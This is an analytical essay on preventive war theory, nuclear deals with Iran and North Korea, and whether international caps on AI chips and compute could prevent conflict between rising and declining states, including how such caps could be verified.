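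In June 2025 Iran held more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on 13 June, and nine days later American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear site at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. At the end of September 2025 the United Nations sanctions that the deal had lifted came back into force.

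The sequence fits the theory of preventive war well. While the cap held, nobody attacked. After it collapsed, the time available to respond shrank to days, and the states that feared a nuclear Iran used force. But American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003, so it might not have built a bomb between 2015 and 2018 even without a deal. Another explanation for the timing of the attack is that in 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on its border, and damaged Iran's air defences. Israel could then expect a war to do it much less harm, which in the models makes an attack more likely even if the expected shift in power stays the same.

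Models of bargaining between two states also leave out third parties such as Israel, which was the state most afraid of an Iranian bomb but was not a party to the nuclear deal and opposed it. The sanctions relief that persuaded Iran to accept limits gave it money it could spend on supporting Israel's enemies, so a concession from one rival strengthened Iran against another.

### The 1994 agreement with North Korea

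The United States had tried a similar exchange with North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, with inspectors present. In return the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, which an international consortium would build. Oil suits an exchange made in instalments because the recipient uses it up. The power reactors ran years behind schedule, and the builders poured the first foundation concrete only in August 2002.

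Two months later American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. Oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear device. The freeze on plutonium had held for eight years. In Iran inspectors monitored both the uranium and plutonium routes, and the deal broke down because the United States reimposed the sanctions it had agreed to lift. In North Korea both sides had grounds for complaint, and historians still disagree about which side's failures mattered more.

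North Korean artillery, rather than the freeze, may have prevented a war. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but the artillery could have devastated Seoul. That threat remained after the agreement collapsed, and the United States did not attack.

### Bargains that leave no trace

Chadefaux argues that counting treaties probably understates how often states bargain over power. A government that expects its rival to react badly to a build-up may never start one, so there is no crisis, negotiation or document to record. He makes the same point about conquest, since a state deciding whether to take a province considers whether others would fight to stop it. His best example is Choiseul, the French foreign minister in the 18th century, who rebuilt the French navy to only two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack.

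Chadefaux also uses the argument to answer critics who say that fear of an imminent attack cannot matter much, since states almost never attack for that reason. He replies that such wars may be rare because governments defuse the situations that would cause them.

The argument also applies to a count by the political scientist Graham Allison, which Abbink and colleagues cite. Allison found 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. If some potential challengers saw the danger and held back, his count omits them, and the true share of wars is below three in four.

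The number of treaties cannot test the claim that states bargain over power, because a lack of treaties could be taken to mean that they bargain quietly. Testing it requires archival evidence that governments considered a build-up and dropped it because of how a rival would respond. Choiseul's navy is one example. Researchers could also check whether restraint is more common where rivals can see a build-up early, as one would expect if the claim is true.

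Another kind of selection weakens Chadefaux's argument. Governments tend to sign limits that require them to give up little, such as a cap on ships their parliaments were unwilling to pay for. The treaties on record may therefore come mostly from disputes that would have stayed peaceful anyway.

Quiet restraint does not always lead to peace. Chadefaux notes that Britain and Germany both eased off in their naval race between 1912 and 1914 because Britain had made clear that it would match every German increase. He accepts that Germany eased off to save money, not to avoid a war. The two countries were at war by August 1914.

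### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers decide how power shifts, so governments' choices cannot distort the sample. Abbink and colleagues had students in Nanjing play 20 rounds of a two-stage game, usually with a new partner each time. In each stage, the rising player offered the declining player a share of 10 tokens. If the declining player refused, the two fought over all 20 tokens, and each paid a cost for fighting.

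In the basic version, the rising player's chance of winning rose from 20% in the first stage to 70% in the second, and fighting cost 5 tokens. The declining player could therefore expect 11 tokens on average from fighting at once (80% of 20, minus 5) but at most 10 from peace, so the theory predicts war every time. If the rising player's chance started at 30%, the declining player could expect only 9 tokens from fighting at once, and the theory predicts peace every time.

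| Version of the game | Rising player's chance of winning | Cost of fighting | Prediction | Rounds with a preventive war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20%, then 70% | 5 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | 30%, then 70% | 5 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 20%, then 70% | 5 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat first | 20%, then 70% | 5 | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner in every round | 20%, then 70% | 5 | War | 37.4% |
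| Costly fighting | 20%, then 70% | 9 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Cheap fighting | 20%, then 70% | 1 | War | 71.8% |

The smaller shift made more difference when the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage. After that offer, declining players fought 46.8% of the time in the basic version and 25.1% with the smaller shift. However, the version with the smaller shift also made the declining player weaker at the start, which may explain some of the drop in wars.

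Binding promises helped less than one might expect, mainly because many rising players promised too little. In 42.2% of rounds they offered fewer than 11 tokens in total, and most of those offers led to war. When they offered at least 11, war followed 31.8% of the time. Rising players did not earn more on average when they could commit, and the gains went to the declining players.

Letting the players chat cut wars by almost half, even though nothing they said was binding. Many pairs agreed on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or 10 in the first and none in the second. Governments may care less about equal splits than students do, so this result may not carry over to diplomacy.

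In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested the prediction that when power is shifting, states are more likely to fight if they expect to deal with each other for longer. A longer future encourages cooperation in many other games, but here it gives the declining player more to lose from a bad peace. His game followed Fearon's model of a single, permanent shift. The rising player's chance of winning a fight went from 0.3 to 0.7, and fighting cost each player a fifth of one period's prize. After each period, the game continued with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7. The theory predicts peace when the continuation probability is 0.3 and war when it is 0.7.

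Tingley had 36 students play under each condition, and each group completed the experiment twice. In the first run, declining players rejected 54% of first-period offers with the longer future and 55% with the shorter one. In the second run they rejected 63% and 51%, a difference that could still be chance (p = 0.08). Over both runs the rates were 58% and 53%, which is not a significant difference.

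The effect was clearer when the rising player offered at least 0.7 of the prize, close to the 0.73 that should have been enough to keep the peace in the shorter game. In the second run, declining players rejected 61% of these offers when the future was longer and 35% when it was shorter. But the rising players chose how much to offer, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one between randomly assigned groups. The results point in the direction the theory predicts, but with so few participants they do not establish much more.

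Both experiments fixed the odds of winning, so neither tests whether people would trade away future strength to avoid a fight. Tingley suggested testing Chadefaux's idea in the laboratory next. Eleven years later, Abbink and colleagues still listed odds that depend on the bargain as future work. They guessed that such odds would make preventive wars more common, because a rising player who conceded too little would look more threatening than before. In Chadefaux's game, by contrast, players can trade the odds directly, and there should be no wars.

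## Does limiting chips and compute limit future power?

In Chadefaux's no-war result, a state's odds of victory depend only on the resource under negotiation. AI chips are far from meeting that condition. A cap on chips changes a state's odds only to the extent that those odds depend on AI systems, and that the quality and number of those systems depend on compute. There is fairly good evidence that AI performance depends on compute, though people often overstate it. There is very little evidence on how much military or economic power depends on AI performance.

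### What a deal could cap

Governments can count and withhold chips, and they can partly observe how developers use them. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, and that engineers can measure the operations a chip performs. But "compute" can refer to several quite different things, and negotiators would have to choose which one a treaty limits.

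| What a deal could cap | Divisibility | Visibility | Reversibility | Closeness to power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Down to one chip, though chips differ in speed | Good for large sites, poor for small hidden stocks | Quick for chips in storage; for scrapped chips, as slow as buying new ones | Close: limits both training and the number of AI systems a state can run |
| Chips made or imported | By the batch | Good, since few firms make them | Orders can restart at once, but the stock takes time to grow | Moderate: leaves the existing stock alone |
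| Data-centre capacity | By the megawatt | Good for large sites | Slow: new sites need buildings and power | Moderate: newer chips do more with each megawatt |
| Single training runs | Any number of operations | Poor from outside the building | Immediate | Close for the quality of the best system, none for the number of copies |
| Chip factories | Lumpy: a few plants supply most of the world | Very good | Years | Distant: affects power only after the chips arrive |

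A rising state that accepts instalments will want a freeze it can undo. Storing chips makes a freeze only partly reversible, because the chips lose value every year as faster ones come out. The rising state therefore permanently loses some strength even under a freeze that looks fully reversible.

A cap on training runs also has a different effect from a cap on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set an outright limit on a single run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts often use as a unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to perform 10^25 operations.

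National stocks are far larger than that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to specific companies, most of which are probably American, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

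On these figures China has about one chip in eighteen. If all its chips matched an H100 and could work together, they would perform 10^25 operations in about six hours and 10^27 in under four weeks. In practice the chips are spread among many owners, and many are slower models, so a real run would take much longer. Still, freezing both states' stocks at today's level would not by itself keep either below the limits in these proposals.

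Counting the chips in each country gives only a rough guide to which state controls them. American companies run data centres abroad, Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and smugglers bring some chips into China. A treaty would have to say whether a chip counts against the state where it is located, the state whose company owns it or the state whose developers use it.

Production of AI chips is much more concentrated than ownership. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips and does most of the specialised packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States), and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Export rules keep those machines out of China, whose chipmakers produce fewer AI chips.

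Koopmanschap and Barten judge that halting new chip production would be feasible today, and that no state could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. But third parties own most of the factories. In Chadefaux's model, the two rivals divide a resource they hold between them, whereas the United States and China could cap chip production only if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands cooperated. Those countries would lose income from the cap and would want something in return.

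### How closely AI performance follows compute

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case that compute largely determines what an AI system can do. Its main proposal is that states should deter each other from racing to build dominant AI systems by threatening sabotage. It also compares AI chips to enriched uranium, because the quantity of fissile material similarly influences the yield of a bomb. As evidence for the role of compute, it cites a correlation of "over 95%" between the compute used and a model's performance on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

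They cite two papers for that figure. In one, *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether tests of AI safety measure anything apart from general ability. They combined each model's results on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, into one score. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the amount of text it trained on. Among 27 models that had been through initial training only, the correlation between compute and the combined score was 96.5%.

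This is a rank correlation, so it shows that models with more compute nearly always ranked higher, but not how much higher. The largest model had 360 times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any measure of scale will put models in roughly the right order over a range that wide.

The link between compute and score is much weaker among models of similar quality. Yi 34B and Falcon 180B, two models in the study that were released within a few months of each other, had almost identical scores (2.74 and 2.75). Falcon took about six times as much compute, based on the amounts of text their developers reported. If two rival states differed as much in skill as these two developers, a sixfold advantage in compute would not give the less skilled state a better model.

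The analysis also has gaps that matter for a treaty. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis because they could not run all the tests on them. When they added one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it scored clearly above every open model. All the models date from within about a year, so the correlation can't show how the compute needed for a given score changes over time. The compute estimate covers only initial training, but some improvement now comes from elsewhere.

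The other paper is by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They studied 77 models from 21 families, a family being a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in their main measure of ability, which corresponds to a correlation of about 95%. Between families, efficiency varied so widely that they could not fit a single line relating compute to ability. They wrote the relationship as

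ability = θ × log(compute) + ν

where θ and ν are different for each family. A cap fixes the compute in this formula and leaves θ and ν free, and those two terms stand for everything else a developer knows how to do.

Because ability grows with the logarithm of compute, each doubling of compute adds the same amount of ability, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 100 to 200. Halving a state's permitted training run would reduce ability by less than a third of the amount that a tenfold increase would add. Small cuts in compute therefore provide little reassurance, unless some military use of AI becomes possible only above a particular level of ability.

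Both papers are good evidence that a state with very little compute can't train the best systems with the methods of its day. Hendrycks and his co-authors cited the figure to support keeping chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and the evidence is enough for that purpose. It is weaker support for a bargain between two large states that both have plenty of chips.

### Better methods on the same chips

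Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. This algorithmic progress includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* studied 231 models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in initial training halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

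More recent estimates are similar or higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) started from the falling price of running models, removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and estimated a gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares that figure with Epoch's and with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three figures are close, but they don't measure quite the same thing, since the cost of running a model can fall without any change in the cost of training it.

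*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) put models that had taken different tests on a single scale to estimate progress. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published the same month by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, gave a far higher figure. It fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. By that measure, the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year.

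The gap arises partly because MIRI included gains from training after the initial run and measured how little compute a developer needs to match a capability level that somebody has already reached. The figure may also be too high. Later developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Many later models also work through a problem at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

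| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | What a frozen stock is worth after two years | Time until a run ten times over a cap fits under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end (halving every 14 months) | 1.8 times | 3.3 times as much | 47 months |
| Epoch AI, central (halving every 8 months) | 2.8 times | 8 times | 27 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 9 times | 25 months |
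| Epoch AI, fast end (halving every 5 months) | 5.3 times | 28 times | 17 months |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 256 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 3,600 times | 7 months |

The estimate in any one row is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, but reports that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may account for most of the gains. If so, a deal would limit them even less, because a state can copy a data set in hours and hide it easily.

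A cap on compute would probably slow this progress as well, since developers test new methods by running experiments on chips. Some methods help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, while some other improvements did nothing for small models or made them worse. Developers limited to small runs might never find the next such method, or might have no use for it. But scarcity can also push developers to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, performed close to the best American models of its time, although its developer trained it on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export rules.

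### Two years with a frozen stock

Suppose a state agrees to freeze its stock of compute at 100 units, and its methods become three times as efficient every year. After one year it can do what would have taken 300 units at the start, and after two years what would have taken 900. Its effective compute has grown ninefold even though it has kept to the agreement.

Without the freeze, effective compute would have grown much more. Ansari notes that the compute behind frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. With the tripling in efficiency, that makes twelvefold growth a year and 144-fold over two years. Ability seems to grow with the logarithm of effective compute, and on that scale the freeze stops 56% of the progress. This is close to a common rule of thumb. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for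 example, assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute and half from better software. If MIRI's range is right, the freeze stops only between a quarter and a third of the progress.

Whether the ninefold growth matters to the other state depends on who else gets it. Suppose each state's probability of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined effective compute. The rising state has 30 units, its rival has 70, and both freeze their chips for two years.

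| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rising state's effective compute | Rival's effective compute | Rising state's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 3 times | 270 | 630 | 0.30 |
| Rising state 4 times, rival 3 times | 480 | 630 | 0.43 |
| Rising state 5 times, rival 3 times | 750 | 630 | 0.54 |
| Rising state 3 times, rival 4 times | 270 | 1,120 | 0.19 |

If both sides improve at the same rate, the freeze keeps the odds the same, but a modest difference in skill changes them. A state whose methods lag can improve the most, because copying is easier than inventing. Suppose the rising state begins a year behind, so its 30 units do the work of 10. Its odds are then 10 in 80, or 0.125, and they rise to 0.3 once it catches up, without any new chips.

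Chadefaux argued that a state can always compensate for its know-how by cutting its material capabilities. This could work for compute in principle, because effective compute is the product of chips and efficiency. But if a state's efficiency tripled every year, it would have to give up two thirds of its chips each year to hold its effective compute constant, leaving it with one in nine after two years. A government seems unlikely to agree to that unless its rival's methods had stopped improving.

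Equal progress on both sides can still be dangerous if some threshold works like the river in Fearon's territory model. If a system that could disable a rival's defences needs 900 units at today's efficiency, and efficiency triples each year, a state frozen at 100 units can build it after two years. Its rival can do the same, and somewhat later so can any third state or large company with a similar stock.

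### Copying, further training and running

A state can have an AI system without training one, because developers in several countries publish the parameters of their models, and anyone with enough chips can download and run them. Estimates of how far these open models trail the best closed ones range from about three months to more than a year, depending on the measure. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, an open model that trails by six months matches a frontier model trained with about 3.5 times less effective compute than the current best. With that lag, a state that trains nothing is much closer to the leader in model quality than the fourteen-to-one gap between the chips Epoch traced to named companies and those it attributed to China would suggest.

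The abilities of closed models can spread too, because a developer can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a practice called distillation. Ansari counts distillation among the ways around compute thresholds, along with splitting a training run across several sites so that no single site has to report it. A cap that covers two states also doesn't stop a company in a third from publishing a strong model, and nobody can withdraw a model once it is public.

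Diffusion of this kind flattens p(r), which brings compute closer to defence dominance in Fearon's sense. A cap would then be less necessary, and the declining state would concede less to get one.

Compute spent after the initial training run also makes a cap on single runs less effective. Developers now give models a great deal of further training, in which they practise tasks and each attempt is scored. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5, and did better on most tests. GPT-4.5 relied on a very large initial run, while GPT-5 relied more on further training. According to outside estimates, GPT-5 probably took less training compute in total (OpenAI doesn't publish the figure), so ranking the two by that measure would probably have put them in the wrong order.

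Further training of existing models used little compute in 2025 because developers had only recently begun to scale it up. As it grows, total training compute will probably rise again. A treaty could also count this compute. One of the four proposals with outright limits, from researchers at MIRI, allows 10^24 operations for a whole run and 10^23 for further training of an existing model.

Even a perfect cap on training would not limit the chips that run finished models. Many models now do better when they spend more computation on each answer, so a state with spare chips can get better answers from a model it is no longer allowed to improve. It can also run more copies. If two states have the same model and one has 14 times the chips, that state can use 14 times as many copies to look for weaknesses in the other's computer networks. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that power will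 depend on both how capable AI systems are and how many chips there are to run them.

A cap on how many chips each side owns limits further training, experiments and the use of trained models, none of which a cap on individual training runs reliably limits. But a cap on chips also takes away the income from serving customers. To preserve that income, the two sides would have to distinguish military or research uses from commercial ones on the same machines, which depends on how well each can see what happens inside the other's data centres.

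### From AI systems to military and economic power

Everything so far concerns how chips affect AI ability. The bargaining models use the odds of winning a war, and no study measures how AI ability changes those odds.

The nearest thing to evidence is a test of hazardous knowledge in a study by Ren and colleagues. Its multiple-choice questions test knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that would be useful to someone building a weapon or planning an attack. Models trained with more compute tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 91% for biology, 83% for chemistry and 86% for computer security. But building a weapon takes more than knowing the answers, and governments that employ weapons scientists already know them.

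Hendrycks and colleagues argue for the larger claim mostly by describing what might happen. They say AI systems that can do skilled work would turn chips into something like a workforce, so chips "may define a nation's power" as wealth and population used to. They also suggest that advanced AI could produce a cyberweapon that wrecks a rival's infrastructure, find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. All of these are possible, and some would suddenly change the balance between nuclear powers, but the paper doesn't estimate how much compute any of them would take.

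Other parts of the same paper suggest that limiting chips might do less to limit power. It calls for more drone factories and lists reorganising armed forces as a separate hard problem, so a state could have excellent AI systems but too few drones or officers to use them. It also allows that economic bottlenecks, such as the legal requirements for building a factory, could keep most of the gains from going to the owners of data centres. The value of a cap on chips depends heavily on how strong the bottlenecks will be, which is unknown.

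In the oilfield example, a deal prevented war only if it stopped at least a quarter of the shift in the odds. Suppose a freeze on chips stops half of the rising state's progress in AI, and the odds rise in proportion to that progress. By that threshold, the freeze prevents war only if AI accounts for at least half of the whole shift. If the freeze stops only a quarter of the progress, AI would have to account for the whole shift. Both cases are unfavourable because they assume the rival gains nothing from better methods. If both states improve their methods equally, a freeze on both stops all of AI's part of the shift, so AI needs to account for only a quarter of the total.

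Governments will have to bargain without knowing these shares, so their beliefs about them matter as much as the true values. Suppose the declining state thinks a freeze would cut its rival's later odds by 0.4, while the rising state thinks it would lose only 0.1. By the reasoning about the price of a freeze, the declining state would concede up to 0.4 and the rising state would accept 0.1, so a deal is easy. If the beliefs are reversed, no deal is possible, however useful a cap would really be. Every public demonstration of what AI can do in war changes both estimates, and it may well change the rising state's more.

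## Could each side check a limit without exposing its secrets?

A freeze on chips reassures a declining state only if it believes its rival is complying. In Chadefaux's models, each state can see exactly what the other holds. Real governments would need inspections, records and technical measures to verify that the other side is keeping to a cap. But inspectors who come to count chips may also learn things that would help their government in a war.

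### Why hidden build-ups lead to war

Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming has four steps:

1. The rising state decides in secret whether to start a build-up.
2. If it does, its rival may receive evidence of the build-up.
3. The rival attacks or keeps the peace.
4. If the rival keeps the peace, the rising state finishes any build-up, and the two states bargain at the new odds.

In this model, if evidence of arming always arrives, the threat of attack keeps the rising state from building. Preventive war can therefore happen only when a state is unsure whether its rival is arming.

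A small version of the game, using the oilfield numbers, shows how good the evidence must be. Suppose the build-up lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.1 and each peaceful division matches the two sides' odds of winning a war. The declining state gets 1.4 in peace if its rival is not building, 1.0 in peace if it is, and 1.3 from attacking at once. It therefore attacks whenever it sees evidence of a build-up. Without evidence, it attacks only if it puts the chance of a secret build-up above one in four.

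The rising state gets 0.6 from holding back in peace, 0.9 from building undisturbed and 0.4 from building and being attacked. If a build-up has more than a 60% chance of leaving evidence, the rising state does better by holding back. At lower probabilities, if the rising state always held back, its rival would never attack on mere suspicion, and the rising state would then do better by building. If it always built, its rival would always attack. In equilibrium, each state therefore acts at random, with the probabilities below.

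| Chance that a build-up leaves evidence | Rising state builds | Rival attacks despite seeing no evidence | Chance of war | Chance of war against a state that is not building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| 30% | 32% | 60% | 64% | 41% |
| 50% | 40% | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| Over 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Better signals steadily reduce the number of mistaken wars. But until they pass 60%, they also make build-ups more common, because the declining state is more reassured when it sees no evidence, and the rising state takes advantage of that. Even with better signals, three in four attacks launched without evidence are mistakes, because the declining state is willing to attack once it thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a build-up.

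If war cost the declining state only 0.05, it would attack once it saw a one-in-eight chance that its rival was arming, and seven in eight of those attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch one against a rival that is not arming.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Although a state can't easily prove its resolve, it can let inspectors verify that it isn't arming. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments rarely do this because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that the other side could use it in a war or an arms race, and sometimes no arrangement can do both.

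They call arms control exceedingly rare, citing the scale of arming rather than a count of agreements. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output, and the arms races in their three case studies account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. These figures are a looser measure of rarity than the share of attempted deals that failed would be.

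In their model, one state can build up its arms and the other can attack, build up in response or offer a deal. Each period of building has a chance h of succeeding and costs k. Monitoring has a chance m of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A deal can hold if

d × (h + m × (1 − h)) × S ≥ d × h × G − k

Here d is the discount factor, S is what the deal saves the two sides together, and G is how much better off the state would be with its new weapons than after the deal collapsed. The left-hand side is the most the deal can offer a state for complying, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

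Suppose a good yields 1 unit per period forever, with d = 0.9. Arming would raise one state's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.7, war would cost each side 0.5, and each period of building costs 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success. Monitoring then needs at least a 49% chance per period of catching a build-up. If each period of building has a 20% chance of success, monitoring needs at least a 61% chance. Monitoring can therefore be imperfect, but a state that can arm faster needs closer monitoring.

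If satellites and spies are good enough to meet this condition, the monitored state doesn't have to open anything. Otherwise it must admit inspectors, and a second condition applies. In the example, the deal must leave the monitored state at least 2.84, or that state would do better to expel the inspectors and build. That leaves at most 7.16 for the monitoring state, which will attack if the inspections have made war worth more than that. Its chance of winning starts at 0.70, and the deal survives only if what its inspectors learn doesn't raise that chance above about 0.77.

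If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would gain no more than it could by arming without a deal, and a deal would save both sides the cost of arming. This result leaves out the cost of inspections, which Coe and Vaynman consider small compared with the cost of an arms race. In a version of the model in their online appendix, both states can arm and inspect each other, and a deal fails if inspections are too dangerous for either one.

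The model also implies that refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. Without a deal, the arming state refuses inspections even though its rival already knows that it is arming, because openness would only make it easier to defeat.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials concluded it had something to hide. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was backing plots against him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

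Debs and Monteiro, who also study this war, argue that inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that permanent inspections of every possible site could have proved it, and they cite the American-led team that searched the country afterwards. But that team worked under a military occupation, which is very different from inspection by consent. Coe and Vaynman also say that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, if the inspections had not endangered the regime. That seems too strong, since the American government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

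Two Cold War negotiations are more directly relevant to limits on compute. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers, but checking the freeze would have required inspections that neither side really wanted. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 because satellites could by then count missile launchers. The negotiators therefore limited silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves.

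The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile in the same plant as the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. American engineers devised an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors could tell which missile was inside while learning little else about it.

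The main weakness of these cases is that the evidence for how dangerous inspections were comes mostly from what officials said at the time, and officials can exaggerate. By 1986 Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding disorganisation than protecting military strength. Still, the fear of inspections appears in very different settings, and between the wars it led Britain to oppose inspections that might have exposed German rearmament.

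### Checks for compute

Ansari rates 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature, so classified work may be further along. The table shows some of these ratings and what each mechanism would expose.

| Check | What it would catch | What it would expose | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry that follows each chip from factory to scrapping | Chips that go missing | How many chips each owner has | Near-term |
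| Locating chips by signal delay | Chips moved to another country | Where the chips are | Near-term, using software |
| Inspectors in data centres | Undeclared chips and altered equipment | Layout, security and perhaps customers | Usable now |
| Identifying workloads from power and network use | Undeclared training | How busy a site is, and with what kind of work | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
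| Rerunning parts of a training run | False claims about the run | The model's parameters and training data, unless the rerun is well protected | Needs research |
| Secure enclaves in chips | False claims about a computation | Little beyond the claim | Needs research for this use |
| Chips that enforce agreed rules | Prohibited use, as it happens | Little beyond the claim, if the design is sound | Needs research |

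The checks that are ready mostly count and locate hardware. Checks that would prove what computations the hardware ran, while exposing the least secret information, still need research.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

A registry would work for new chips because so few factories make them. A server at a known location can confirm where a chip is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer without copying the chip's secret key. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

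A list of data centre locations would also give the other side a list of targets. This matters little for the largest sites, which anyone can find on satellite images, but a government would be much less willing to reveal a small site used by its intelligence services.

Neither check covers chips that are already missing. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that something like a million chips may remain unaccounted for worldwide, and they expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other forms of verification do. How well it works depends on the size of the site:

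- A site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment on a fairly small building, which makes it stand out on satellite images.
- A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel or supermarket.
- A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

The stricter the cap on training runs, the smaller the hidden sites that inspectors would have to find. At 40% of peak speed, a site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, would perform 10^24 operations in about a month. That is the strictest limit on a single run among the proposals compared. The same site would need about 80 years to reach 10^27, the loosest limit.

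The 10,000-chip figure comes from one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better by adding intercepted communications and informers. But the analysis assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

### Checks inside a declared data centre

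The easiest thing to confirm in a data centre is that its chips are switched off. Inspectors can do this by watching the power supply, which reveals almost nothing about what the chips did before. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the fallback when other checks leave doubt.

To confirm that working chips are serving customers and not training a new model, an inspector has to know something about what they compute. A cap that restricts only large training runs therefore needs more revealing checks than a freeze that leaves surplus chips idle.

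Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals available from outside the machines, such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Splitting a training run between sites may also help to hide it. One project that did so exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which would make the usual pattern of network traffic harder to recognise.

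A more direct check is to rerun part of the training. The developer regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data it used next. A verifier then repeats a few stretches of the training and checks whether the results match the saved parameters. In a version by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, software on each chip also stores a digital fingerprint of the parameters so that the developer can't rewrite the record later. Inspectors then examine the logs of a sample of chips.

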